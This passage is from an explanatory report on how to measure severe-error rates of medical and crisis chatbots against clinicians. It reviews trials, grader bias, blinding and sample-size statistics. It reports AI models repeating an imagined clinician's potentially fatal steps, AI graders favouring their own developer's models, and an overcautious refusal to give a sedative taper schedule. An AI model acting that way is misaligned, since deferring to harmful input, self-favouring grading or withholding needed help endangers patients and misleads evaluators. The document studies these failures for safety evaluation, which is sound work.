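| From admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is good evidence that the model was better on average at diagnosing from notes. Unlike the studies of triage, the study gave people and AI the same patients and information. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models, so the gap is probably larger now.

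The study is much weaker evidence about severe errors. The earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains that the researchers selected only patients admitted to the hospital, so the sample could not have included a stroke patient whom an emergency physician had wrongly sent home. Both physicians in the comparison were internists rather than emergency physicians, and they could not examine the patients.

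With only the triage notes, o1 failed to list a close diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients, while the two physicians failed for 34 and 38. We don't know how many of these failures could have killed someone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield similarly criticizes the paper for not analyzing where, or for which patients, the model fails.

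Another of the paper's experiments did look at dangerous diagnoses, using teaching cases for which physicians had listed the "cannot-miss" diagnoses. o1-preview (an early version of o1) earned a perfect score for its written reasoning on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. It also included a median of 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, but this was not significantly better than the results of attending physicians or doctors still in training. This comparison used only 18 cases, too few to show that the model and the physicians were equally safe.

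### When the AI repeats the physician's mistake

Hospitals often present AI as a second check on a physician's judgment, which helps only if the AI doesn't make the same mistake. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 difficult published cases. They showed AI models the reasoning of an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps. Physicians had already graded those steps for potential harm.

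| Model | Repeated steps that could cause severe harm | Repeated steps that could cause death |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 78% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 38% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 31% | 11% |

Two-thirds of the 21 model configurations repeated fewer steps as the potential harm rose, but even 11% is a lot for advice that could be fatal. The clinician's reasoning was deliberately bad, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. They show what might happen when a physician most needs a second opinion.

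When Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps the model repeated fell from 32% to 5%. A hospital could also ask the AI for its opinion before showing it the physician's.

Correct suggestions also had a strong effect. When the imaginary clinician's list included the right diagnosis, all 21 configurations became more likely to include it, although some may simply have copied it. Testing the AI only with good physicians would therefore make it look safer than it is with poor ones.

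### Kenyan clinics and the search for fewer deaths

The most informative trials in working clinics come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship, so the results may not carry over to physicians. AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o, uses the notes they type to warn them of possible mistakes. A red alert means the problem could endanger the patient.

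Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits the AI tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and the child "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Missing the defect would have been the kind of severe omission that an AI checker should prevent, but one story can't show how often it does.

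The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who did not know which visits had involved the AI. The share of patients who said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with AI and 4.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it.

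A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days in 2025 (the Google study had 98). Experts then decided which patients had treatment failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers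 were 90 and 585. If the first clinic had sicker patients, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

The quality of care did seem to improve. Expert reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. As in the earlier study, these apparently better decisions did not clearly improve patients' health, perhaps because most people with minor illnesses recover anyway.

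Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, including 11 where it was clearly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Since little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified choices must have involved disregarding good advice. The physicians in the NOHARM experiment also disregarded good advice from GPT-5.4.

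Severe harm was too rare for the trial to show whether AI made care safer. There were 27 hospitalizations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. In a later analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group had died or been hospitalized. The confidence interval ranges from a 70% reduction in the odds of such an event with AI to nearly a doubling.

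Reviewers who look for harm caused by the AI can also miss its failures to help. If AI Consult shows no alert for an infant with meningitis and the clinician sends the child home, a reviewer may blame the clinician or the disease. Comparing death rates between the groups would reveal such failures, but only in a large enough trial.

The trial's design made severe events even rarer. The researchers excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, and 14 days is too short to see the effects of a missed cancer or many heart defects. They state that the lack of a difference is not evidence that care with and without AI is equally safe. They cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospitalizations would take more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial.

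## Testing people and AI on the same cases and grading the results

In a matched test, clinicians and the AI answer the same cases, and graders who don't know who wrote which answer look for severe errors. This is much cheaper than a trial large enough to compare deaths, and evaluators can fill the test with dangerous cases instead of waiting for rare ones to turn up. But every step can bias the result in favor of the clinicians or the AI.

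### Defining a severe error and drawing the cases

Evaluators should write down what counts as a severe error before anyone answers a case. Lopez and colleagues gave their raters WHO's definitions of harm and had a second clinician independently label 114 of the proposed steps. General definitions still don't settle some hard cases. For example, a person might tell the chatbot that the crisis line has kept them on hold for an hour, and the chatbot might reply that they should call the crisis line. If evaluators decide whether that is a severe error only after learning that the chatbot did it 30 times, they can choose whether the chatbot or the human baseline scores better.

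*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions, shows how much one grading rule can matter. In one scenario, a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own response under a detailed protocol, it scored the omission 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Flash graded with a simpler rubric that allowed at most 1 for a refusal that pointed the patient to usable help.

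Across the benchmark, Claude found harm in 551 answers, and Gemini found none in 477 (87%) of them. Two physicians who applied Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so the disagreement between Gemini and Claude probably comes more from the rubric than from the choice of grader.

Cases should be drawn at random from the conversations or visits the AI will handle, with extra dangerous ones added and the results reweighted afterwards. Other ways of choosing cases can favor either the people or the AI. Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered excessive caution in at least four models, which makes the test harder for AI than ordinary questions would. Public exam questions favor the AI because it may have seen the answers in training. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz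 and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using 100 eye cases published after the models' training data ended.

Rewording a case can change its clinical meaning. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an AI rewrite 60 triage cases in a patient's voice, a physician found that eight of the new versions had altered the urgency or the content. Four of those had softened the signs of urgency. An AI that saw only the softened versions would appear worse at recognizing urgency than a clinician who saw the originals.

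### Recruiting clinicians and equalizing conditions

If the baseline is the average counselor at a crisis line, the evaluator should pick counselors at random from the line's roster, including the night shift. Testing only those keen enough to volunteer favors the humans. The test setting may favor the AI, because no life depends on the answers and a bored counselor may skip a question they would ask a real caller.

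The clinicians and the AI also need the same information. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's chatbot took histories from 98 patients before their appointments. The chatbot had only the text chat, while the clinicians later saw the patients and also received the chat, including the AI's list of possible diagnoses. Graders found no significant difference in safety between the AI's and the clinicians' treatment plans, but the clinicians may have borrowed from the AI, which would hide any advantage it had.

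Time is harder to equalize. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), 16 physicians rated answers to 85 cases for accuracy and completeness without knowing who had written them. Answers from all four versions of an AI system scored higher than the physicians' answers. The paper suggests that clinicians lack the time, rather than the knowledge, to list everything a patient needs to know. An unhurried test would show what physicians know, but a test at working pace is a better guide to whether to release an AI because it comes closer to what patients get.

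Giving both sides the same information has a similar drawback. If counselors and the chatbot read the same transcripts, the test compares their judgment fairly, but the counselors can't hear slurred speech as they could on a call. An evaluator with enough resources should run one test with identical transcripts and another in which each side works as it normally would.

### Running the AI as patients will use it

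The AI in the test should be the same version as the product, with the same instructions and safety features. Google's researchers switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 patients because the original had become slow, so their results combine data from two systems.

Technical settings can matter even more. Gringras capped the length of answers, and GPT-5.2 often returned nothing, almost always because it had hit the cap. GPT-5.2 had the second-worst omission score of six models when the empty answers were counted as the worst possible omissions, and the best score when they were excluded. Counting them is unfair if the real product has no such cap, but excluding them hides a serious fault if it does.

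Evaluators should run each case many times because an AI's answers vary, and they should report the average over all runs. Some take a majority vote instead, which favors the AI. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice on a case in 10% of runs, a majority vote over three runs will be dangerous only about 3% of the time, but a patient who asks once has a 10% chance of getting that advice.

### Hiding who wrote each answer

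Graders who know who wrote an answer may mark an AI down out of distrust, or a colleague up out of sympathy. Even with names removed, they may recognize the AI's answers, which tend to be longer and tidier. In the Google study, the researchers cut both sides' lists of diagnoses to the same length and had an AI put all the treatment plans into one template. They then checked 270 outputs by hand for changes in meaning. But if the AI listed meningitis sixth and the clinician listed only four diagnoses, cutting both lists to four would make it look as though the AI had missed meningitis.

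The choice and style of citations may also reveal which system wrote an answer, so *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) treats its comparison of answers with citations as secondary.

Evaluators can check the blinding by asking graders to guess the author. Google's graders guessed right 59% of the time, which is close enough to 50% to be luck. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists guessed right 32 of 50 times (64%), so the blinding may have partly failed.

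In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians correctly identified whether the author was a human or an AI only 26% of the time. People who can't tell should be right about half the time, so the low score isn't evidence of good blinding. These physicians seem to have had a firm but mistaken idea of how AI writes. A grader who disliked AI would have penalized the human author by mistake.

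The choice of graders matters even when the blinding works. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), graders compared an AI's answers with those of the experts who wrote the cases. Consultants preferred the AI's answer 36% of the time, fellows 55% and residents 67%. A developer could therefore improve an AI's results by hiring less experienced graders, so evaluators should set the graders' seniority in advance.

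### A worked case: the MIT triage benchmark

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, gave ten physicians and five AI models the same patient descriptions and asked whether each patient could manage at home, should come in to be seen, and needed a test, referral or other resource. Three physicians read each version of a case, and none saw more than one version. They produced 7,356 annotations. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%.

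The right answer was whatever most of the three physicians had said about the unaltered case, so each physician's own vote helped set the answer key. This favors the physicians, because three people tossing coins would each match their own majority 75% of the time, while an AI tossing a coin would match it only 50% of the time. Each model's answer was the majority of three runs, while the physicians' score averaged individual answers, which favors the AI.

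The researchers also made versions of the cases in which they changed only the patient's gender, by swapping or removing it. On these versions, physicians who had not voted on the answer key matched it about 88% of the time, and so did GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-4o's small lead on the unaltered cases means little.

The wording of patients' messages mattered more. When the researchers had GPT-4o make some messages more colorful by adding words such as "really" and "very", its own accuracy on the three questions fell by 10 points. The published figure's baseline includes exam-style cases with no colorful version, but the fall is about the same without them. The physicians' score fell too, and the size of the gap depends on which cases we compare.

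| Cases compared | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| All cases from the two sources that have colorful versions | Down about 10 points | Down about 5 points |
| Only cases on which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same | Down about 5 points | Up about 1 point |

Using all the cases probably exaggerates the drop in the physicians' scores, because their own votes counted in their favor on the original versions but not on the colorful ones. Using only the stable cases understates the drop, because it leaves out every case in which the new wording changed the majority's answer. Either way, GPT-4o lost 5 or 6 points more than the physicians did, which is good evidence that it was more sensitive to wording.

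Small changes in the wording of a patient's message can make a model's advice dangerous. One cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty swallowing. When the researchers made the message sound slightly less certain, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit and tests, while most of the physicians still recommended both.

However, the benchmark does not give a severe-error rate. "Come in to be seen" covers both a clinic appointment and the emergency department, so a model that sent a stroke patient to a clinic the following week would get full marks. Developers have also released much stronger models since GPT-4o, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform. Evaluators could run newer models on the same cases.

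### How much graders disagree

Suppose two graders each read the example service's 5,000 crisis conversations and each flag 100 for severe errors, but they flag only 50 of the same conversations.

| | Grader B: severe error | Grader B: no severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: severe error | 50 | 50 |
| Grader A: no severe error | 50 | 4,850 |

They agree on 4,900 conversations, or 98%, but each rejects half of the severe errors the other flagged. They would have agreed on 96% even if they had never flagged the same conversation.

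Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each flagged 2% of conversations at random would agree 96.08% of the time (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98). With an observed agreement of 98%, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

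The table below gives kappas from real studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether AI answers were correct and agreed on 80–89% of them. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI grader and human annotators judged whether counselors' replies in 100 sample dialogues were harmful, and agreed on 78–87%. Misaghi and colleagues had two AI graders rate 1,500 answers to their eye cases.

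| Graders | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (Gourabathina and colleagues) | Whether a patient can manage at home | 0.67 |
| Physicians (German clinical questions) | Whether an answer is correct | 0.56–0.66 |
| Two physicians (Gringras) | Harm from omissions, with partial credit for near agreement | 0.58 |
| An AI and human annotators (*MHSafeEval*) | Whether a counselor's reply is harmful | 0.33–0.39 |
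| Two AIs (Misaghi and colleagues) | Whether the diagnosis is right | 0.86 |
| The same two AIs | Whether the answer is harmful | 0.60 |
| The same two AIs | How severe the harm is | 0.37 |

These values are not strictly comparable, because the scales and the mix of cases differ. But in the eye study, where the same graders judged the same answers, they agreed much less on the severity of harm than on the diagnosis. The results also depended on the grader. One AI grader found harm in 22.5% of the leading models' answers, and the other found it in 33.2%.

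*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports a second measure beside kappa because kappa falls when one label dominates. But for severe errors, a low kappa can be a useful warning, since the rare label is the one that matters. Evaluators should also report the share of one grader's severe-error labels that the other grader confirmed, which is only 50% in the example.

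Perfect agreement can be uninformative too. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), clinicians and an AI grader checked 30 outputs for invented content and passed all of them, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed just as well.

### Automated graders

The MIT benchmark includes more than 226,000 AI responses, far more than physicians could grade by hand. Evaluators often use an AI to grade free-text answers, and it can do well. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of AI models matched expert panels' scores more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases.

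The main worry is that AI graders are too lenient. Afrasyab deleted part of patients' messages and checked whether AI replies showed appropriate uncertainty. Of 50 replies, one independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%, while four AI graders approved 66–84%. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the strictest AI grader approved about as many replies as the other clinician.

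AI graders also tended to favor models from their own developer. Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5 was about 10 percentage points more likely to approve its own replies, which was enough to change which model looked safest. With the same rubric, Gringras found the least harm from omissions when Google's models graded and the most when Anthropic's did. Evaluators should therefore use graders from several developers, excluding the developer of the AI being tested.

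McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report how well human graders agreed with each other and whether anyone compared the automated grader with people. For severe errors, that comparison must include many dangerous answers, because a grader can match physicians on thousands of harmless answers and still miss most potentially fatal errors.

### When false flags outnumber real errors

Suppose a grader catches all 100 of the example service's severe errors but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If the grader reads all 1,000,000 conversations, there will be about 10,000 false flags and 100 true ones, and the chatbot will seem about 100 times as dangerous as it is. If the grader reads only the 5,000 crises, there will be about 49 false flags, and the measured error rate in crises will be about 3% instead of 2%.

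The evaluator needs to find those 5,000 crises without relying on the chatbot's own alarms. If the 100 severe errors are crises the chatbot failed to detect, its alarms would miss all of them.

A small difference in how often graders wrongly flag harmless conversations can also reverse the comparison with people. The average counselor in the earlier example makes a severe error in 2.5% of crises, or 125 in 5,000. Suppose graders wrongly flag 1% of counselors' harmless conversations but 2% of the chatbot's, perhaps because they recognize its style and distrust it. They would count 174 errors for the counselors and 198 for the chatbot, even though the chatbot made 25 fewer.

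### Second review and adjudication

A second grader can remove most false flags by reviewing the flagged conversations without seeing the first grader's reasons. Suppose the second grader judges 90% of the 149 flags from the 5,000 crises correctly. The two graders then agree that 95 conversations contain severe errors, but are wrong about 5 of them. They disagree on the other 54, 10 of which contain real errors. If a third expert settles all 54 correctly, the final count is 105, close to the true 100.

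The same procedure works badly on the full million conversations. The second grader would have to read about 10,100 flagged conversations, nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes each, and would still uphold about 1,000 false flags along with 90 true ones.

Evaluators can also settle disagreements by taking the median of three ratings, as the Google study did, or by requiring unanimity for a "severe" label, as *First, do NOHARM* (2025) does. They should choose the rule in advance and apply it to both the AI and the clinicians. If a developer can contest flags against the AI but nobody contests flags against the clinicians, only the AI's error count will fall.

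The third expert also needs to know what the disagreement is about. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician review 15 disputed triage answers. The physician always agreed with at least one of the two AI graders about what the answer literally recommended, but the physician's view of what would have been appropriate fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six cases. Most of the dispute was therefore about the answer key, so reading the answers more carefully would not have resolved it.

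The second grader should also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because reviewing only the flagged ones cannot reveal errors that the first grader missed. This check takes a lot of reading when errors are rare. If the first grader had missed 20 of the 100 severe errors, a sample of 500 unflagged crises would contain only about two of those 20.

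## Estimating error rates too low to see in an ordinary test

Even perfect graders can't find errors that didn't happen during the test. The example service's chatbot makes 100 severe errors a year, yet a random sample of 1,000 of its conversations has a 90% chance of containing none. An evaluator who finds none still has to estimate how high the true rate could be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot makes a severe error in a share p of cases. It gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the luckier a clean result would be. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

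(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit for the error rate is about 3/n after n cases without an error. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule, for any n above 30, to check reports of operations with no complications.

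Similar reasoning gives a limit when the test finds a few errors.

| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Limit after 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 0.47% |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 0.63% |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 1.05% |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ n | 1.70% |

When a test turns up no errors, the lower limit on the error rate is always zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. So a thousand error-free cases can't show whether a chatbot fails once in 2,000 cases or once in a billion.

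The rule assumes that the cases are independent and randomly sampled from real use, and that graders catch every error. If graders catch only 80% of errors, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

Errors are often not independent, because they cluster on particular questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), the 15 worst questions each drew high-risk errors from more than half of the 34 models tested. Suppose a chatbot always mishandles one kind of crisis, which makes up 2% of all crises. A test of 150 randomly chosen crises has about a 5% chance of including none of that kind. If the evaluator instead picks 15 crises at random and runs each ten times, that chance rises to 74%, and all 150 answers could look safe.

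### What 98 patients can rule out

In Google's clinic study, 114 patients in Boston began a chat, 100 finished it, and Brodeur and colleagues analyzed the 98 who also saw a clinician. The supervising physicians stopped none of the chats. They were instructed to stop one if someone was in immediate danger, the AI seriously distressed the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop.

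By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 stops a year in a service with 1,000,000 annual conversations. The limit for each of the two models the researchers used is about 6%, since each handled only about half of the patients. The researchers chose the sample size for practical reasons, not to rule out any particular rate.

The 3% also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints. One person who had booked for something else still turned out to want help with a mental health problem and had to leave the study. Such people would regularly use a chatbot open to the public.

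Stops are also an imperfect measure of severe errors, because a patient's request to end the chat would have counted as a stop, while a dangerous omission that the supervisor overlooked would not. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because the AI had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. One such event in 98 puts the upper limit on the true rate at almost 5%. The researchers concluded that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

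### Ruling out one error in 10,000

To show that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations without one. Published safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a test of 520 prompts finds no harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as 1 in 174. For the largest test it reviews, with 2,100 prompts, that limit is 1 in 701. If a model's true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 prompts would find no harm 59% of the time.

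For the example service, the evaluator can avoid most of this work by testing only crises. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would contain about 150 crises, and 150 crises without a severe error are enough to put the upper limit at 2% per crisis. If the chatbot makes no severe errors in other conversations, this is equivalent to a limit of 1 in 10,000 conversations, but it takes 150 test cases instead of 30,000.

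Requiring zero severe errors also fails good systems. A chatbot that makes a severe error in 1% of crises, half the permitted rate, would pass a 150-crisis test only 22% of the time. An evaluator could instead test 525 crises and allow up to five errors, which also puts the upper limit on the error rate at 2%. The same chatbot would pass that test 57% of the time.

### The same problem with self-driving cars

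The same problem arises in proving that self-driving cars are safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

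Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then without killing anyone. At the human rate, 0.014 deaths would be expected over that distance, so the absence of deaths provided almost no evidence about the cars' rate of fatal crashes.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many deaths it would take to estimate the rate to within 20%. The margin of error on a count of x events, as a share of the count, is about 1.96 ÷ √x, so x has to be (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96. Cars as safe as human drivers would drive 8.8 billion miles before causing 96 deaths, which would take the 100 cars 400 years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

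A reply on an engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, questions the use of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles. But a fleet that size is close to a commercial release, and the public would share the road with it before anyone knew how safe it was.

The chatbot's owner faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Observing 96 severe errors takes 4,800 crises, or nearly a year of live service. By then, around 100 people would have been exposed to severe errors, and the owner would know only that the error rate was between about 1.6% and 2.4%. Monitoring after release still matters, but it can't replace a test beforehand. Chatbots have one advantage over cars, since a developer can run thousands of written crises overnight. The slow parts are finding realistic cases, grading the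 answers, and getting people to answer the same cases.

### How many cases a comparison needs

If the AI's true severe-error rate is p₁ and the human rate is p₂, each side must handle about this many cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

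The formula gives the number of crises needed to distinguish the chatbot's 2% from a hypothetical 2.5% for the average counselor as 7.84 × 0.043975 ÷ 0.000025, or about 13,800 each for the chatbot and the counselors. The example service would take almost three years to receive that many. If counselors spent half an hour on each test case, they would need 6,900 hours, about a year's work for four people.

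Across all conversations, the two rates are 1 and 1.25 in 10,000, so the formula gives about 2.8 million conversations on each side. Only about 14,000 of each 2.8 million would involve a crisis, and the evaluator would gain nothing from reading the rest.

The required number depends heavily on the baseline. The table uses the invented failure rates from the earlier comparison.

| Baseline | Failure rate | Crises needed on each side |
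|---|---|---|
| Best quarter of counselors | 1% | 2,300 |
| Average counselor with a supervisor | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Average counselor | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| Care otherwise available | 13% | About 90 |

A small study could therefore show that the chatbot beats the care otherwise available, if researchers could find out what happens to people without the chatbot. Finding out whether it beats the average counselor would be much harder.

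Giving the chatbot and the counselor the same cases can reduce the number needed. Only cases on which exactly one of them fails help to tell their error rates apart. If half of the chatbot's errors fall on crises that the counselor also mishandles, about 7,800 shared crises are enough. If their errors are unrelated, sharing the cases barely reduces the number.

Real tests are often far smaller. In *PresenceBench* (2026), which evaluates how language models adapt to a user's state, one version of the system failed a basic safety standard in 6 of 72 cases and the plain version in 1 of 72. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.6 percentage points in favor of the first version to 15.7 against it, so the result doesn't establish that the first version is less safe or that the two are equally safe. *PresenceBench* rightly treats it as a reason for further testing.

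### The human rate is uncertain too

Measuring a chatbot's error rate precisely over a million runs doesn't help much if the human baseline comes from a small test. Suppose the chatbot's rate is known to be exactly 2%, while counselors made severe errors in 10 of 400 test crises. The counselors' measured rate is 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 4.5%, so the chatbot could be much safer than the counselors or much more dangerous. Even with the chatbot's rate known exactly, the evaluator would need about 7,600 crises handled by counselors to detect the half-percentage-point difference with 80% power.

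Kalra and Paddock had an easier task because the United States counts its traffic deaths (about 32,000 a year) and estimates the miles its drivers cover, while no comparable count exists for crisis counselors. They treated the human rate as known and acknowledged that this made their figures a best case.

Comparing upper limits is worse than comparing estimates. If the chatbot makes no errors in 1,000 crises and counselors make none in 100, the rule of three gives upper limits of 0.3% and 3%. The chatbot looks ten times as safe only because its test was ten times as large. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing interventions this way can lead to incoherent decisions, and that combining several limits compounds the rule's pessimism.

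### How a loose margin passes a dangerous system

No test can prove that two error rates are identical, so evaluators often test whether the AI is not much worse than the human baseline. Before the test, they must set the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest amount by which the AI may be worse than the baseline and still pass. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the AI's error rate minus the human rate. The AI passes if the whole interval is below the margin.

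A non-inferiority test is stricter than looking for a significant difference and finding none. Significant differences are hard to find in a small sample, so a bad system can pass simply because too few cases were tested. In a non-inferiority test, a small sample widens the confidence interval, which makes it harder for the system to pass.

The weak point is the margin. The table shows what different margins allow if counselors make a severe error in 2.5% of crises. The last column gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing if the AI is exactly as good as the counselors.

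| Margin | Highest AI rate allowed | Additional severe errors in 5,000 crises | Crises needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3% | 25 | 15,300 |
| 1 point | 3.5% | 50 | 3,800 |
| 2 points | 4.5% | 100 | 960 |
| 5 points | 7.5% | 250 | 150 |

A loose margin makes the test cheaper but allows more errors. A margin of 5 percentage points would be modest if people failed 40% of the time, but counselors fail in only 2.5% of crises, so it lets the AI make up to three times as many severe errors as they do. With 1,000 crises on each side, a chatbot that fails in 5% of crises, twice the counselors' rate, would pass about 84% of the time. Its owner could then call it "non-inferior" even though it would make 125 more severe errors a year than counselors would.

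In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) describe an older version of Google's chatbot as non-inferior to 21 primary care physicians across 100 simulated cases. The AI did better on many measures. At the third visit, for example, specialists judged 98% of its plans free of significant errors, against 89% of the physicians' plans. But on avoiding inappropriate tests at that visit, the AI scored 88% and the physicians 90%. The difference was not significant, but if we treat the two sets of 100 plans as separate samples, the AI could be about 11 points worse, so it would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin on that measure. Liévin and colleagues say the system is not ready for clinical use.

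### Filling the test with dangerous cases

An enriched sample is a test set in which evaluators include extra dangerous cases, then reweight the results to match real life. Suppose an evaluator of the example service tests 2,000 crisis conversations and 2,000 others.

| | Share of real conversations | Tested | Severe errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crises | 0.5% | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Other conversations | 99.5% | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |

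The raw error rate of 1% (40 errors in 4,000 conversations) would imply 10,000 severe errors a year. This is too high because crises made up half of the test conversations but are only 0.5% of real ones. Weighting the error rate for each type of conversation by its real share gives 0.005 × 2% + 0.995 × 0% = 0.01%, or 100 severe errors a year. A random sample would have needed 400,000 conversations to include 2,000 crises.

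Despite the zero in the second row, the true rate of severe errors in ordinary conversations could be as high as 0.15%, by the rule of three. Across 995,000 conversations, that would mean almost 1,500 severe errors a year. The uncertainty about crises is much smaller, from roughly 70 to 135 errors. An evaluator who reports only the crisis results is assuming that ordinary conversations produce no severe errors.

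The method also assumes that the evaluator knows how common crises are and has chosen typical ones for the test. If crises actually made up 1% of conversations, the reweighted total would be half what it should be. If the test crises were more obvious than real ones, reweighting could not correct for it.

The most serious weakness is that the test can miss dangerous situations nobody thought to include. Suppose 200 people a year hide a suicidal crisis behind questions about a pet's medicine, and the chatbot mishandles half of these conversations. These 100 extra severe errors double the yearly total to 200, but a test without such cases still gives an estimate of 100. The 2,000 ordinary conversations, if chosen at random, would include only 0.4 such cases on average. Evaluators can reduce this risk by adding cases from complaints, incident reports and near misses, though these cover only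 problems that somebody has already noticed.

### Weighting errors by severity

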